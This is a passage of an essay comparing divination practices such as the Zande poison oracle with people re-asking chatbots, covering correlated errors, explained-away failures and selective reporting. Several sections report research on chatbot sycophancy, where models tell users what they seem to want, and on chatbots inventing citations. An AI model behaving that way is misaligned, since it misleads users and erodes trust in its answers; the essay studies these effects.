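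Asking until satisfied can also make informative advice nearly useless. A better adviser might give the welcome answer 60% of the time when it is true and 40% of the time when it is false. A single welcome answer is then one and a half times as likely if the good news is true as if it is false. But a user who allows five tries and stops at the first welcome answer will get one 99% of the time if the news is true and 92% of the time if it is false. They learn almost nothing from that answer unless they also remember how many unwelcome ones came before it.

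The Tiv used repetition for the opposite purpose. They required at least four matching signs, which makes a verdict harder to reach. If each sign is a coin toss, four given signs will all indicate guilt about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). The rule would work very well if the signs carried information. Suppose that each sign is right 70% of the time, that errors are independent, and that guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand. Four signs will then all be right 24% of the time and all be wrong less than 1% of the time, so a unanimous verdict will be right in about 97% of cases.

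If the signs are like coin tosses, the rule only makes verdicts rarer. The 6% figure assumes that the diviner reads exactly four signs. With six signs, at least four will indicate guilt 34% of the time, and a diviner who keeps throwing until four agree will always get them eventually. Hong and Henrich do not give the number of throws, so it is unclear how strict the Tiv rule is.

The Yi check on a proposed sacrifice combines both kinds of repetition. If the cracks in the sheep's shoulder blade are unfavorable, the client has to repeat the whole procedure until a favorable sign appears, so the check only looks like a second test. If each reading is a coin toss, half the families will get approval at the first attempt, three quarters by the second, and all of them if they keep going. The final approval is therefore no evidence that the sacrifice will work. The Yi still have a sensible reason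 to continue, since each round may propose a different animal, much as a doctor may try another drug.

### Why more answers are not more evidence

These calculations assume that answers are independent, but a chatbot's answers are not. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce different replies, but all the replies reflect the same model's tendencies. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) describes questions on which most of a model's attempts may give the same wrong answer. If a model gives a particular wrong answer 80% of the time, four attempts will all give it about 41% of the time, so a user who followed the Tiv rule would often accept it.

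Consulting several chatbots helps less than one might expect. If two models both missed a multiple-choice question with three wrong options and were guessing at random, they would pick the same wrong option a third of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models agreed substantially more often than that, and that the errors of more accurate models coincided more. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the correct answer often lost the vote.

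Agreement between models is still useful on some problems. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that checking for agreement could identify good reasoning better than using models trained to grade each step. This method failed when the models shared a convention. In one chemistry problem, all four models gave the energy per mole when the expected answer was per gram.

One Xiaohongshu user consulted DeepSeek, Doubao and Gemini about career and wealth, found them roughly consistent, and concluded that the reading "should be accurate". But divination has many shared conventions, and the three models have probably all learned from similar texts what a given birth chart means. They may agree because they have learned the same tradition, as three students who read the same astrology manual would, and their agreement is not evidence that the tradition can predict anyone's career or wealth.

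### How the question shapes the answer

A chatbot also responds to what the user seems to want. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, illustrate this with two conversations about intermittent fasting. A user who suggests that science supports it is told the evidence is encouraging, while one who suggests it is a fad is told they are right to be skeptical. Someone who rewords a question after a disappointing reading may reveal which answer they want, so each new attempt can be more likely to please them than the last.

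Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, cite a 2025 study of this sycophancy by Wang and colleagues. When users stated a wrong answer as their belief, the models agreed 64% of the time on average, ranging from 47% to 95% across seven model families. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an experiment in which asking "are you sure?" reversed 46% of answers, even though the question offered neither an opinion nor new evidence.

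Sycophancy varies with the user's wording and the subject. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) tested 14 models and found that user opinions swayed all of them, especially on difficult questions. Confident wording and references to outside sources had more effect than claims of expertise. Switching to a newer chatbot is unlikely to solve the problem. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested 102 models from 17 companies, including leading products of September 2026, and found that every one gave more points for the user's initial leaning than against it. It found no trend toward more sycophancy over time.

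Batista and Griffiths use probability theory to explain why agreeable answers mislead even a rational user. Suppose the user mentions a hypothesis, *h\**, and the chatbot replies with examples that would be typical if *h\** were true. It draws its data, *d*, from p(*d* | *h\**) rather than from the world. A user who mistakes these examples for independent evidence multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by p(*d* | *h*) and grows more confident in *h\**. But the expected belief of such users, averaged over all the hypotheses they might have mentioned, is the same after the first exchange as before, so as a group they get no closer to the truth.

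The researchers tested this on 557 people, who had to discover the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but someone might guess that they had to rise by two. In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and rated their confidence, and between rounds the chatbot showed them a new sequence. The share who found the rule was 5.9% with an ordinary version of GPT-5.1 and 29.5% with random sequences of even numbers. Confidence rose by about 5 points out of 100 with the ordinary chatbot and fell by 57 with the random sequences. More people left the random condition before giving a final rating, so the exact difference in confidence is uncertain.

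In another condition, the researchers instructed the chatbot to confirm each person's guess with sequences that also obeyed the true rule. Only 8.4% of these participants found the rule. A chatbot can therefore mislead people with examples that are all correct, by leaving out the ones that would have surprised them. A puzzle about numbers has low stakes, and Batista and Griffiths caution that people may respond differently when they discuss beliefs they care about.

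Users' habits of checking may also encourage sycophancy. In Cheng and Reshidi's mathematical model, a company wants its chatbot to look as reliable on the user's topic as it is on the tasks the company advertises. The company gains nothing directly from agreeing with users. If users check every answer equally often, its best policy is to exaggerate, because bold answers suggest a well-informed source. If they check surprising answers sufficiently more often than others, it does best by moving some answers closer to what users already believe, because users are less likely to check those. The model describes incentives and does not show that any company acts this way. People who ask again only when a reading contradicts their hopes are checking in a similarly lopsided way.

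Sycophantic advice can still be useful. Cheng and Reshidi cite a 2026 study by the economists Conlon and Schwardmann, who found that measurably sycophantic AI advice made people's choices less polarized on average. A reply that leans toward the user's view may still include something they had not considered.

Asking again can expose a bad answer more easily than it can confirm a good one. A user could ask the same question in two new chats, hinting at opposite answers. If the chatbot agrees with both hints, its agreement is not evidence for either answer. If it gives the same answer both times, the hints didn't change its answer, but it may still be repeating an error that other models share. The Xiaohongshu users who distrusted DeepSeek because its readings conflicted were therefore reasoning well. When one of them complained of getting different results from the same birth data, another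 suggested, "Try it again with GPT."

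## How failed answers are explained away

If the user who suggested trying GPT was serious, they were blaming one chatbot for the conflicting readings. Anthropologists call this a secondary elaboration, an explanation that blames the circumstances of a failure and leaves belief in the method intact. The best-known examples come from the Zande poison oracle. Scholars have argued since the 1950s about whether people who explain failures this way are reasoning well.

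### The poison oracle at work

Evans-Pritchard lived among the Zande between 1926 and 1930. The poison, *benge*, was a red powder from a forest creeper. Eva Gillies explains in her introduction to *Bruxaria, Oráculos e Magia entre os Azande* (2005), a Brazilian edition of Evans-Pritchard's 1937 book, that the operator mixed the powder with water and squeezed the liquid into a fowl's beak. Some fowls died in convulsions, some recovered, and others seemed unaffected. A chemical analysis in England later showed that the powder resembled strychnine.

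The Zande thought the poison worked only if someone spoke to it. *Oracles* (Leeson, 2014) describes how the questioner spent five or ten minutes setting out the case, much as he would before a chief. He might then ask the poison to kill the fowl if a named neighbor had bewitched his hunting, and to spare it if the neighbor was innocent. The verdict counted only if a second fowl met the opposite fate when he reversed the request.

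Evans-Pritchard watched 49 of these tests, in which 22 fowls died and 27 survived. If each fowl independently had a 45% chance of dying, about half of all double tests would end in a contradiction, with both fowls dying or both surviving (0.45² + 0.55²). Contradictions would be even more common if both fowls received poison from the same unusually strong or weak batch. The Zande must therefore have often needed to explain them.

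Before colonial rule, a prince's poison oracle settled charges of adultery and witchcraft, and an accused person's best defense was to request a consultation. According to *Spiders In and Out of Court*, people could appeal against a verdict all the way up to the king's oracle, which used the same technique as the others. An appeal therefore produced a more authoritative answer without better evidence.

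### The explanations the Zande gave

When the oracle answered yes and then no to the same question, the Zande had at least eight explanations. *The Stability of Beliefs* (Polanyi, 1952) repeats three from Evans-Pritchard's list. The gatherers might have collected the wrong variety of poison creeper, the owners of the forest might have taken offense and spoiled the poison, or someone might have broken a taboo by having sex or eating certain meats before the consultation.

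*Understanding in Philosophical Anthropology* (1970) quotes Evans-Pritchard's remark that the Zande saw as well as he did that a false prophecy needed explaining. They might say that witchcraft had corrupted the poison used in their oracle, and so treat the failure as further evidence of witchcraft. They also used termites as an oracle, and could blame a wrong answer on the insects having been too hungry to attend to the question.

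Evans-Pritchard asked what would happen if someone gave a fowl the poison without first speaking to the poison. People told him they did not know and that nobody would waste good poison on finding out. If he had tried it and the fowl had died, Polanyi reports, they would have said that the poison was bad and taken the death as proof.

Some of their judgments about poison were easier to check. They tested each new supply before using it. If the poison killed every fowl, they called it "foolish". If about four medium-sized fowls in a row survived, they stopped the session and later threw the poison away. They could make these judgments before anyone had asked an important question.

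### How a set of beliefs absorbs objections

Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, wanted to know how the oracle kept its reputation through so many failures. He gave three reasons.

Polanyi called the first of these "circularity", meaning that believers answer an objection to one belief by relying on the others. A man who doubts a poison oracle's verdict can say the poison was bewitched, and if he doubts that too, he can ask another oracle. Polanyi retells an explorer's story about two men who went to gather honey. One found four full trees and the other only one. A lion killed the lucky man, and a soothsayer consulted an oracle and declared that his companion had turned into the lion out of envy. The companion denied it, but confessed after an ordeal by poison went against him. Polanyi thinks he confessed because he trusted the oracle too. But the story also mentions torture, which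 is a simpler explanation for a false confession.

The second reason is that believers have a reserve of explanations for failed answers. Polanyi calls this reserve "epicyclical", after the extra circles astronomers once added to their models of planetary motion to make them fit observations. He found the same thing in a Soviet trial of twelve Poles, only one of whom refused to confess. The prosecution took his denial as a sign that the other eleven confessions were genuine.

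The third is "suppressed nucleation", a term borrowed from the way crystals begin to form. To see *benge* as an ordinary poison, a person would have to put many observations together. But the observations come one at a time, and each seems pointless to someone who does not yet have the idea of a natural poison, so the rival theory never begins to form.

Polanyi argued that scientists protect their theories in similar ways. The chemist Svante Arrhenius proposed a law about how substances split into charged particles in water. It fitted weak electrolytes such as acetic acid, which split only partly, but measurements showed from the start that it failed for strong ones such as common salt and sulfuric acid. For more than thirty years, textbooks listed these failures as "anomalies", and chemists gave up the law only when someone worked out a better one. Polanyi believed that science was right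 more often than magic, but he thought no rule could tell a scientist when to stop making excuses for a theory. He also thought that people who prefer science to magic have good reasons, but cannot fully state them without declaring their own belief in science.

### Horton on keeping count

The anthropologist Robin Horton, who did fieldwork among the Kalabari of Nigeria, thought there was a clearer difference between oracles and science. In *African Traditional Thought and Western Science* (1967), he accepts that a scientist whose experiment fails may blame dirty apparatus, much as an oracle's operator would. But scientists also keep count of the failures, and they turn against the theory when failures pile up. Polanyi's own example supports Horton, because the chemists who excused the anomalies also measured them and printed them in textbooks, where anyone with a better theory could use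 them.

Horton describes a sick man who follows a diviner's advice and doesn't recover. The man decides that the diviner was fraudulent or incompetent and tries another, who names a different spirit and may explain why the first diviner missed it. This can go on until the man dies. Neither he nor his neighbors count the successes and failures to see whether divination works at all.

The Kalabari attributed illness to ancestors, heroes, water spirits or medicine spirits, any of which could cause much the same symptoms. When a remedy failed, the next diviner could say that the first diviner had chosen the wrong spirit. If only one spirit could have caused a given illness, a failed remedy would have counted against the theory of disease itself.

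Horton thought people in traditional societies avoided keeping count of failures because they knew of no other system of ideas, and doubting their own would have threatened them with chaos. He quotes an Ijo man who, when a missionary told him to throw away his gods, asked whether God really wanted people to climb a tall palm tree and then let go.

This part of Horton's argument is less convincing. In *Understanding Alien Belief-Systems*, Peel (1969) studied the Aladura churches of western Nigeria, which promised healing through prayer. Many people tried several churches and prophets, and when prayers went unanswered they were more likely to give up on prayer for a while than to resign themselves. The Yi adults who put the success rate of divination and magic at 64% on average could evidently also think about how often these practices failed. Horton could reply that the churchgoers and the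 Yi had access to hospitals and so knew of an alternative.

### Whether the oracle was meant to be accurate

Horton's count matters only if oracles should be judged by their accuracy, which the philosopher Peter Winch doubted. Evans-Pritchard had written that scientific ideas agree with objective reality and Zande ideas about witchcraft do not. Winch replied, as Dennis and Rooke explain in *Zande magic and the Dawkins delusion*, that this comparison needs a concept of reality that makes sense outside science, and that Evans-Pritchard didn't have one. Winch also argued that the Zande treated verdicts as guides to action, not as hypotheses. Evans-Pritchard's own experience gives this some support, since he ran his household by the poison oracle and found it "as satisfactory a way of running my home and affairs as any other".

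Alasdair MacIntyre, another philosopher, thought outsiders were entitled to judge whether a people's concepts made sense, as well as describe their rules for using them. His example was a group of Aboriginal people who carried a stick or stone and treated it as its owner's soul. He could describe how they spoke about it, but he thought the practice made no sense. Winch answered that MacIntyre was using "intelligible" in two senses, one for what makes sense to the people and one for what makes sense to us. Dennis and Rooke side with Winch. They argue that nobody can both understand Zande practice in its own terms and explain it as a series of mistakes.

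The excuses are evidence against the strongest version of Winch's view. The Zande explained why verdicts were wrong, which football captains never have to do for a coin toss, so the Zande must have expected the oracle to be right. Critics can therefore judge the oracle by a standard that its users shared, without first settling what reality is. Evans-Pritchard's contented household shows only that an arbitrary answer does little harm in many everyday decisions, because they turn out well enough whichever way they go.

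*Understanding in Philosophical Anthropology* criticizes Winch but uses his advice against Horton. It argues that experiments make sense only to people who think hidden laws operate with mechanical regularity. The Dinka of Sudan sometimes explained a failed sacrifice by saying that Divinity had refused it. If a god is free to refuse, one failure is only weak evidence about whether sacrifices work. But many failures would still be some evidence, just as a man whose brother may refuse him a loan can learn over the years whether asking is worthwhile.

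Peel wanted sociologists to ask why people found a belief reasonable, rather than who was right. He pointed out that doctors and faith healers excuse failures in similar ways, for example by saying the disease was worse than they had thought. He added that people avoid performing a rite when they could not explain its failure, so they don't pray for rain at the start of the dry season. If people pray only when rain is likely, the prayers will usually seem to work.

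Polanyi, Horton and Peel agree that scientists also explain away failed predictions. Horton thinks scientists differ from people who consult oracles because they keep count of how their predictions turn out, while Polanyi doubts that any count can settle when to abandon a theory. Peel leaves the question of truth to others, and Winch denies that counting correct predictions measures how well the oracle served its purpose.

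### Later readings

The economist Leeson argues that the Zande benefited from the oracle because it ended petty quarrels that no court could handle. Suppose two neighbors have offended each other and each can apologize or refuse, with these invented payoffs. If only one apologizes, he gets 0 and the other gets 2. If both apologize, each gets 1, and if both refuse, each gets −1. In Leeson's model, neighbors who cannot coordinate each refuse half the time, so a quarter of quarrels continue and each man averages 0.5. If both obey an oracle that picks one of them at random to apologize, each averages 1. Neither gains by disobeying alone, because the man told to apologize would get −1 instead of 0 by refusing, and the other would get 1 instead of 2 by apologizing.

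The same calculation works if neighbors toss a coin and know that the result is chance. It explains why they might want a verdict they can both accept, but not why they would invent eight explanations for a contradictory verdict. Leeson adds that people would ignore the oracle if they thought it could be wrong. Excuses might therefore have protected a useful institution, whether or not anyone intended them to.

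French (2011) argues in *Partial Structures and the Logic of Azande* that Zande beliefs about witchcraft resemble the theoretical beliefs of Western science, and he represents both with a logic that allows for inconsistencies. Geschiere, in *Rereading Witchcraft, oracles, and magic among the Azande, fifty-five years later*, questions how orderly the Zande system was. Evans-Pritchard wanted to show Western readers that another culture was coherent, whereas recent studies of witchcraft emphasize uncertainty and disorder. If some Zande were less sure of the oracle than Evans-Pritchard's book suggests, they had less reason to explain away its failures.

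### How much a failure should count

People can keep count of an oracle's failures and still accept some excuses for them. An invented example shows how an excuse can be reasonable while the failure still lowers belief in the oracle. Suppose a client is 90% sure that the oracle is valid. A valid oracle is wrong 5% of the time with good poison and 50% of the time with bad poison, and one batch in five is bad. A worthless oracle is wrong 50% of the time with either kind of poison.

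A valid oracle then fails 14% of the time overall (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.5), compared with 50% for a worthless one. By Bayes' rule, each failure multiplies the odds that the oracle is valid by 0.14/0.50, or 0.28. The client starts with odds of 9 to 1, and one failure reduces them to 2.52 to 1, a belief of about 0.72. A second failure lowers belief to 0.41 and a third to 0.16.

The client would be right to suspect the poison after the first failure. There is a 51% chance that the oracle is valid and the poison was bad, and only a 28% chance that the oracle is worthless. But the client's belief in the oracle should still fall from 0.90 to 0.72, because a worthless oracle is more likely to fail than a valid one.

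The table compares this client with three others. The second client keeps using one batch of poison, the third assumes after every failure that the poison was bad, and the fourth somehow knows before each consultation that the poison is good.

| Failures in a row | New batch each time | Same batch each time | Poison always blamed | Poison known to be good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
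| 1 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.01 |

A client who gets three failed answers from a poison oracle while using the same batch of poison can reasonably keep trusting the oracle, since one bad batch would explain all three failures. The sensible response is to get new poison and see whether the failures stop.

A client who blames every failure on bad poison learns nothing from failures, because bad poison would make a valid oracle wrong as often as a worthless one. If the client still counts successes, their confidence that the oracle is valid can only rise. Suppose a worthless oracle is right five times out of ten. Counting only the successes would raise the client's confidence from 0.90 to more than 0.99, while counting all ten verdicts would lower it to 0.19. These figures don't allow for failures that nobody mentions.

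### Excuses for chatbots

Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, recorded how people reacted to a chatbot's mistakes. Participants read three short conversations between the chatbot and a fictional user, Alice. In one, the chatbot gave the wrong time for a booking. In another, it cited an article that did not exist. In the third, Alice said she liked problem solving and teamwork, the chatbot suggested nursing or teaching, and she asked whether it would have said the same to a boy.

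Participants wrote how they would react, and the researchers sorted their answers into categories. For the booking, 18% called the error minor, 12% blamed the user's input or behavior, and 10% expected the AI to learn or improve. For the career advice, 40% called the error minor and 10% blamed the user. For the invented article, 4% blamed the user and 14% expected the AI to improve.

The study's main analysis covered 162 people, but these percentages seem to be based on more. For example, 40% of 162 is not a whole number of people, whereas 40% of 195 is exactly 78. The figures match the 195 people recruited, or 194 for the invented article, so they probably include pilot participants and others whom the researchers excluded from the main analysis. The categories for the invented article add up to 106%, so some answers must have fallen into more than one, and adding the percentages would overstate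 how many people made excuses.

Not all of these answers were excuses. A wrong booking time that the chatbot corrects immediately may really be minor, and some participants did not think the career advice was a mistake. Others became more cautious. After the invented article, 18% expressed distrust and 15% expected to change how they used the chatbot. One participant would not have been angry about a single mistake, but would probably have stopped using the chatbot because it might make another.

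Some participants said the chatbot lacked the information it needed for the booking, while others blamed its training data or programming for the career advice. When the researchers asked more generally whether chatbots are responsible for what they do, about 31% pointed to the people who make or use them. People can thus attribute a chatbot's mistakes to several causes, as the Kalabari do with illness. If a better prompt doesn't help, a user can blame the training data next. But chatbot users know of many other sources of advice, so Horton's explanation, that people make excuses because they can imagine no alternative, does not fit them.

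Chatbots also supply their own excuses. In a study by Ashktorab and colleagues, participants chose between a bare apology, an apology that expressed sympathy, and one that explained the error. They preferred the explanation overall, although not for the career advice. About half of those who chose it said they liked being given a reason, while 12% of those who rejected it complained that it made excuses or shifted blame. The paper cites a study by Kim and Song, which found that humanlike agents regained trust better by blaming themselves, and machinelike agents by blaming outside circumstances. People may therefore find an explanation more or less persuasive for reasons unrelated to its accuracy.

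The experiment provides limited evidence about loyalty to a failing adviser. Participants imagined one error at a time, the chatbot always corrected it, and Alice always thanked the chatbot. The participants' answers show which excuses come readily to mind, but not whether people would keep making them after repeated mistakes.

### Telling a sound excuse from an empty one

Some excuses for chatbots are true. The wording of a question affects the answer, as the experiments on sycophancy showed, and newer models correct some of the faults of older ones. Claude Opus 4.7 handled the question about clingy texts better than Sonnet 4.6 had. But the test of 102 models found no sign that sycophancy was growing or fading, so a newer model may have the same fault.

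A user can help separate a sound excuse from an empty one by checking whether it predicts when the adviser will fail. Suppose a chatbot gets a booking time wrong and someone blames a missing time zone. If that explanation is right, the chatbot should make such errors when the user leaves out the city and get the time right when the user includes it. Anyone can try both, and if the chatbot still gets the time wrong with the city included, the excuse was mistaken. By contrast, "you must have prompted it badly" fits every failure unless someone says what a good prompt would look like.

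A sound excuse for some failures makes the others count for more. Someone who says in advance which batches of poison are bad can ignore failures from those batches, but a single failure with good poison then lowers their belief from 0.90 to 0.47 in the table.

The Zande met this standard in part. They threw away poison that spared fowl after fowl, and they could have checked before a consultation whether anyone had broken a taboo. But their test of the poison showed only that it killed some fowls and spared others, which would also be true of a worthless oracle. Blaming the anger of the forest's owners was an even weaker excuse if people thought of it only after a verdict had proved wrong.

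Scientists can fail the same test. From the 1890s, the chemist H. B. Baker reported that extremely thorough drying could stop some normally fast chemical reactions. He sometimes dried his samples for up to three years, so when other chemists could not repeat his results, it seemed reasonable to assume that their samples were still damp. That excuse would have been sound if someone had first measured the moisture and stated how dry a sample had to be. But if the only sign of sufficient dryness was that the reaction stopped, no failed attempt could have counted against Baker. Polanyi says that chemists eventually lost interest in these results without disproving them.

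An explanation that someone thinks of only after a failure may still be correct. Investigators usually learn why a bridge collapsed by examining the wreckage. They can then test their explanation by using it to predict which other bridges are in danger. A chatbot user can do the same by writing down the suspected cause of an error and checking whether it predicts the next few errors. A general warning that AI can make mistakes is true but doesn't help with this, because users can't tell from it which answers to doubt.

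Users can test the hope that the next version will be better if they name a task and say how much improvement they expect. Even if the hope is justified, it is no reason to trust the current version. Someone who expects the next model to stop inventing articles has good reason to look up every article the current one cites.

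## How failures drop out of what people tell each other

People can only explain away failures they know about. Someone who has consulted a diviner three or four times in their life has witnessed few failures, and knows about the rest only if other people mention them. If people talk about a method's successes more than its failures, it can gain a better reputation than it deserves, even among listeners who reason carefully about everything they hear.

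### Why people rely on hearsay

Hong and Henrich give three reasons why people seldom test divination for themselves. When an answer is uncertain and mistakes have serious consequences, people tend to learn from others instead of experimenting. Many methods take training, so a layperson cannot try them alone. Some people never get the chance to consult a diviner, though they may still have an opinion about diviners.

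A few personal trials would be weak evidence about whether divination works, because nobody expects a diviner to be right every time. A method that worked three quarters of the time would still have about a 16% chance of failing at least twice in three attempts. A client who saw two failures in three attempts could therefore reasonably give more weight to the neighbors' reports than to their own experience.

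Relying on others is usually sensible. Few people have personally checked which mushrooms are poisonous, and doing so could kill them. But people learn about an oracle from others in two ways, and both can mislead them. Hong distinguishes testimony, which is stories about how consultations turned out, from observation, which is seeing other people consult the oracle when they are unsure what to do.

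### A model of belief across generations

Hong and Henrich built a computer simulation to find out when these sources would lead people to overrate a practice. Each simulated person's belief about how often the practice works is a beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible the person finds each success rate from 0 to 1. The curve is determined by α, roughly a tally of the evidence that the practice works, and β, roughly a tally of the evidence that it doesn't. The average of the curve is α/(α+β).

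Suppose a woman starts with α = 1 and β = 1, an average of 0.5. She consults a diviner four times and gets two right answers and two wrong ones, so her average stays at 3/6, or 0.5. Then she hears 20 stories, 18 of them about successes. Her α is now 21 and her β is 5, so her average rises to 0.81. Her own experience has little effect on the average because she has so little of it. This assumes that she gives a story as much weight as one of her own consultations. Hong and Henrich say that how people actually weigh the two is an open question.

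In each generation of the simulation, newcomers start with a prior, the values of α and β they hold before seeing any evidence. They update it based on which members of a sample from the previous generation used the practice and what results those people reported. To decide whether to use the practice themselves, each person draws a success rate *p* at random from their own curve and consults if *p* × *b* > *c*, where *b* is the benefit of a successful consultation and *c* is the cost. If the benefit is five times the cost, they consult whenever *p* is above 0.2. They update their belief again from the result, and the next generation learns from them.

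The simulated people don't compare the practice's success rate with chance. Hong and Henrich think this is realistic, because many problems go away by themselves and people credit whatever memorable thing they did beforehand. Hong's 2022 doctoral dissertation, *The Evolution of Ineffective Technologies in Human Societies*, provides some evidence for this. Yi participants rated a diviner who correctly predicted the sex of 50 out of 100 unborn babies. Over half called the diviner's ability mediocre, and more than a quarter called it high or very high. Fewer than 15% thought that someone guessing at random would get 50 right, and most expected a much lower score. Being right half the time will impress people who expect random guesses to be wrong more often than that.

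### What the simulations found

Hong and Henrich set the true success rate at 0.1. With a weak prior (α = 1) and full reporting of failures, the average belief settled at 0.11, close to the truth. It rose to 0.22 when the prior α was 10 and to 0.34 when it was 20. A prior α of 20 has the same effect on belief as remembering 20 successes that nobody has seen. One person with enough experience could outweigh it, but each generation starts from the same prior, so the population never learns the true rate.

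This result depends heavily on each generation starting afresh. Hong and Henrich count inherited worldviews as part of the prior, along with intuitions that people may be born with. Inborn intuitions would return in every generation, but parents who have seen many failures could pass on a weaker version of their worldview.

There is some evidence that intuition can keep people using a practice that doesn't work. *Cognitive appeal promotes the persistence of inefficient solutions* describes an experiment in which ineffective solutions survived because they appealed to people. However, the experiment tested only one kind of appeal, visual similarity, and the solutions were much simpler than divination. Hong and Henrich also cite contrary evidence from Margaret Mead, who found that among the Manus of Papua New Guinea, adults were more prone to magical thinking than children. If intuition were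 the main cause, we would expect the children to be at least as prone to it.

In another set of simulations, people left out none, 30% or 60% of their failures. Beliefs stayed much closer to the true rate when people reported every failure. The size of the effect is uncertain because the caption listing the average beliefs misprints the share of unreported failures as 0.13 in one case and zero in the other two, which contradicts the text. The dissertation repeats the error.

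### The arithmetic of missing failures

If a method succeeds at rate *r*, and people mention every success but leave out a share *θ* of the failures, the success rate in their stories is *r*/(*r* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *θ*)).

Suppose, for illustration, that a method is right half the time and that 60% of its failures go unreported. Out of 100 consultations, listeners will hear about 50 successes and 20 failures, so even if every story is true, the method will seem to succeed about 71% of the time. With the simulation's true success rate of 10%, listeners would hear of a 14% rate if people left out 30% of failures, and 22% if they left out 60%.

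The 71% is close to Yi adults' average estimate of how often divination or magic works, which was 64%, but the similarity proves little. If the true rate were 50%, leaving out 44% of failures would raise it to 64%. The rate would also be 64% if no failures were left out and 64% of sick people got better whatever the diviner recommended.

### Comparing stories with the true rate

To measure the bias, researchers need to know how often a method really works. Predicting a baby's sex is a good test case, because a worthless method will be right about half the time and the answer is hard to reinterpret afterwards. Hong and Zinin's *The Psychology and Social Dynamics of Fetal Sex Prognostication in China* examines such predictions in Chinese historical texts, from oracle bone inscriptions to local histories.

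One method of predicting a baby's sex comes from a mathematics textbook written between the third and fifth centuries. In its example, a woman is 29 and nine months pregnant. The reader starts with 49, adds 9 for the months and subtracts 29 for her age, which leaves 29, and then subtracts 1, 2, 3 and so on until the next number is too large to subtract. This leaves 1, and an odd number means a boy. Other predictions came from dreams. A classic poem linked dreams of bears with boys and dreams of snakes with girls, but a county history reported that a local diviner took snakes to mean boys and was right eight or nine times out of ten. If that figure were correct, the poem's rule about snakes would have been wrong that often.

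According to Hong, about 90% of the predictions recorded in such texts were successful. If leaving out failures were the only reason for this, writers would have had to omit about 89% of them. But Hong and Zinin note that writers may also have invented successes, or that people who knew the outcome may have persuaded themselves that there had been a sign. Dreams are especially suitable for this, because nobody can check what an emperor's mother dreamed before he was born. The 90% figure therefore reflects what an educated reader would have found in books, not how often ordinary families kept quiet about wrong predictions.

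Chinese writers did admit that predictions could fail. Wang Mengying, a Qing dynasty medical writer, had spent three decades studying ways to tell a baby's sex from the mother's pulse, and wrote that all of them were sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Readers can't learn from a general admission like this how often the methods fail, so it does little to correct a collection of stories in which nearly every prediction comes true.

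Modern consumers leave out failures too. *How Feedback Biases Give Ineffective Medical Treatments a Good Reputation* (de Barra, Eriksson and Strimling, 2014) compared Amazon reviews of a book on the Atkins diet with clinical trials of the diet. After six months, 64 of 69 reviewers (93%) reported losing at least 10 kg, while 19 of 71 participants in one trial (27%) lost that much. On average, reviewers reported losing about 25 kg, and people in the trials lost about 7 kg.

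If the two groups were otherwise alike, a dieter who had lost that much would have to be about 35 times as likely to write a review as one who had not. In the terms of the simulation, 97% of failures would be missing. Both figures are probably too high, because the groups were not alike. The trial participants were all premenopausal women, some reviewers may have exaggerated, and people who gave up the diet after a month could not write a six-month review. Fake reviews are a less likely explanation, since the gap was about the same size in all ten periods examined between 1996 and 2012.

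De Barra and colleagues also tested whether the bias affects decisions. They showed people two diets, one with ordinary Amazon reviews and one with reviews the researchers had selected and edited to match the diet's true results. People were more inclined to choose the diet with the ordinary reviews. The participants only imagined starting a diet, so the experiment doesn't show what they would have eaten.

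Selective reporting can make the worse of two treatments look better. Suppose that one diet takes 3 kg off everyone, while another takes 20 kg off one person in ten and does nothing for the rest. The first is better on average, by 3 kg to 2 kg. But if only people who lose at least 10 kg write reviews, the second diet will have only reviews from people who lost 20 kg, and the first will have none.

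Some of the successes people report are coincidences. The survey in *Post Hoc Bias in Treatment Decisions* found that people tended to favor continuing a treatment if some improvement had followed it, although the treatment had not necessarily caused the improvement. The same mistake might make them more willing to recommend the treatment to others.

Coincidences become more impressive when people have many methods to choose from. Hong makes this point about Chinese rainmaking, where communities knew many different rituals. Suppose a district tries 20 rituals three times each, and each attempt has a 50% chance of being followed by rain anyway. The chance that rain follows all three attempts of at least one ritual is 93%. People will probably talk about that ritual, and a listener who doesn't know about the other 19 has no reason to suspect luck.

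### When use looks like belief

People also judge an oracle by whether others consult it. According to Hong, they infer that people who use divination must believe in it, and that if those people believe in it, it probably works. Some Yi reasoned the same way about ghosts, asking why people would perform the rituals if there were no ghosts.

When a consultation is cheap compared with what the client might gain, visiting a diviner is an unreliable sign of belief. A sick man who thinks a diviner has one chance in ten of finding the cause may still pay three dollars to try. Hong and Henrich found that Nuosu clients were often skeptical, and a neighbor who saw them with a diviner at the market could easily have mistaken them for believers.

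The simulation's rule for consulting can show how quickly the inference weakens. In this invented example, doubters have α = 1 and β = 9, for an average belief of 0.1, and believers have α = 9 and β = 1, for an average of 0.9. An observer at first thinks a neighbor is equally likely to be a doubter or a believer, and then sees the neighbor consult. Nearly all believers consult at every price in the table.

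| Benefit divided by cost | Belief needed to consult | Doubters who consult | Chance that the neighbor is a believer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | above 0.2 | 13% | 88% |
| 10 | above 0.1 | 39% | 72% |
| 20 | above 0.05 | 63% | 61% |
| 1,000 | above 0.001 | 99% | 50% |

Seeing a neighbor consult a diviner is good evidence that the neighbor believes in divination when the benefit is five times the cost, but almost no evidence when it is a thousand times the cost, because then nearly all doubters consult one too.

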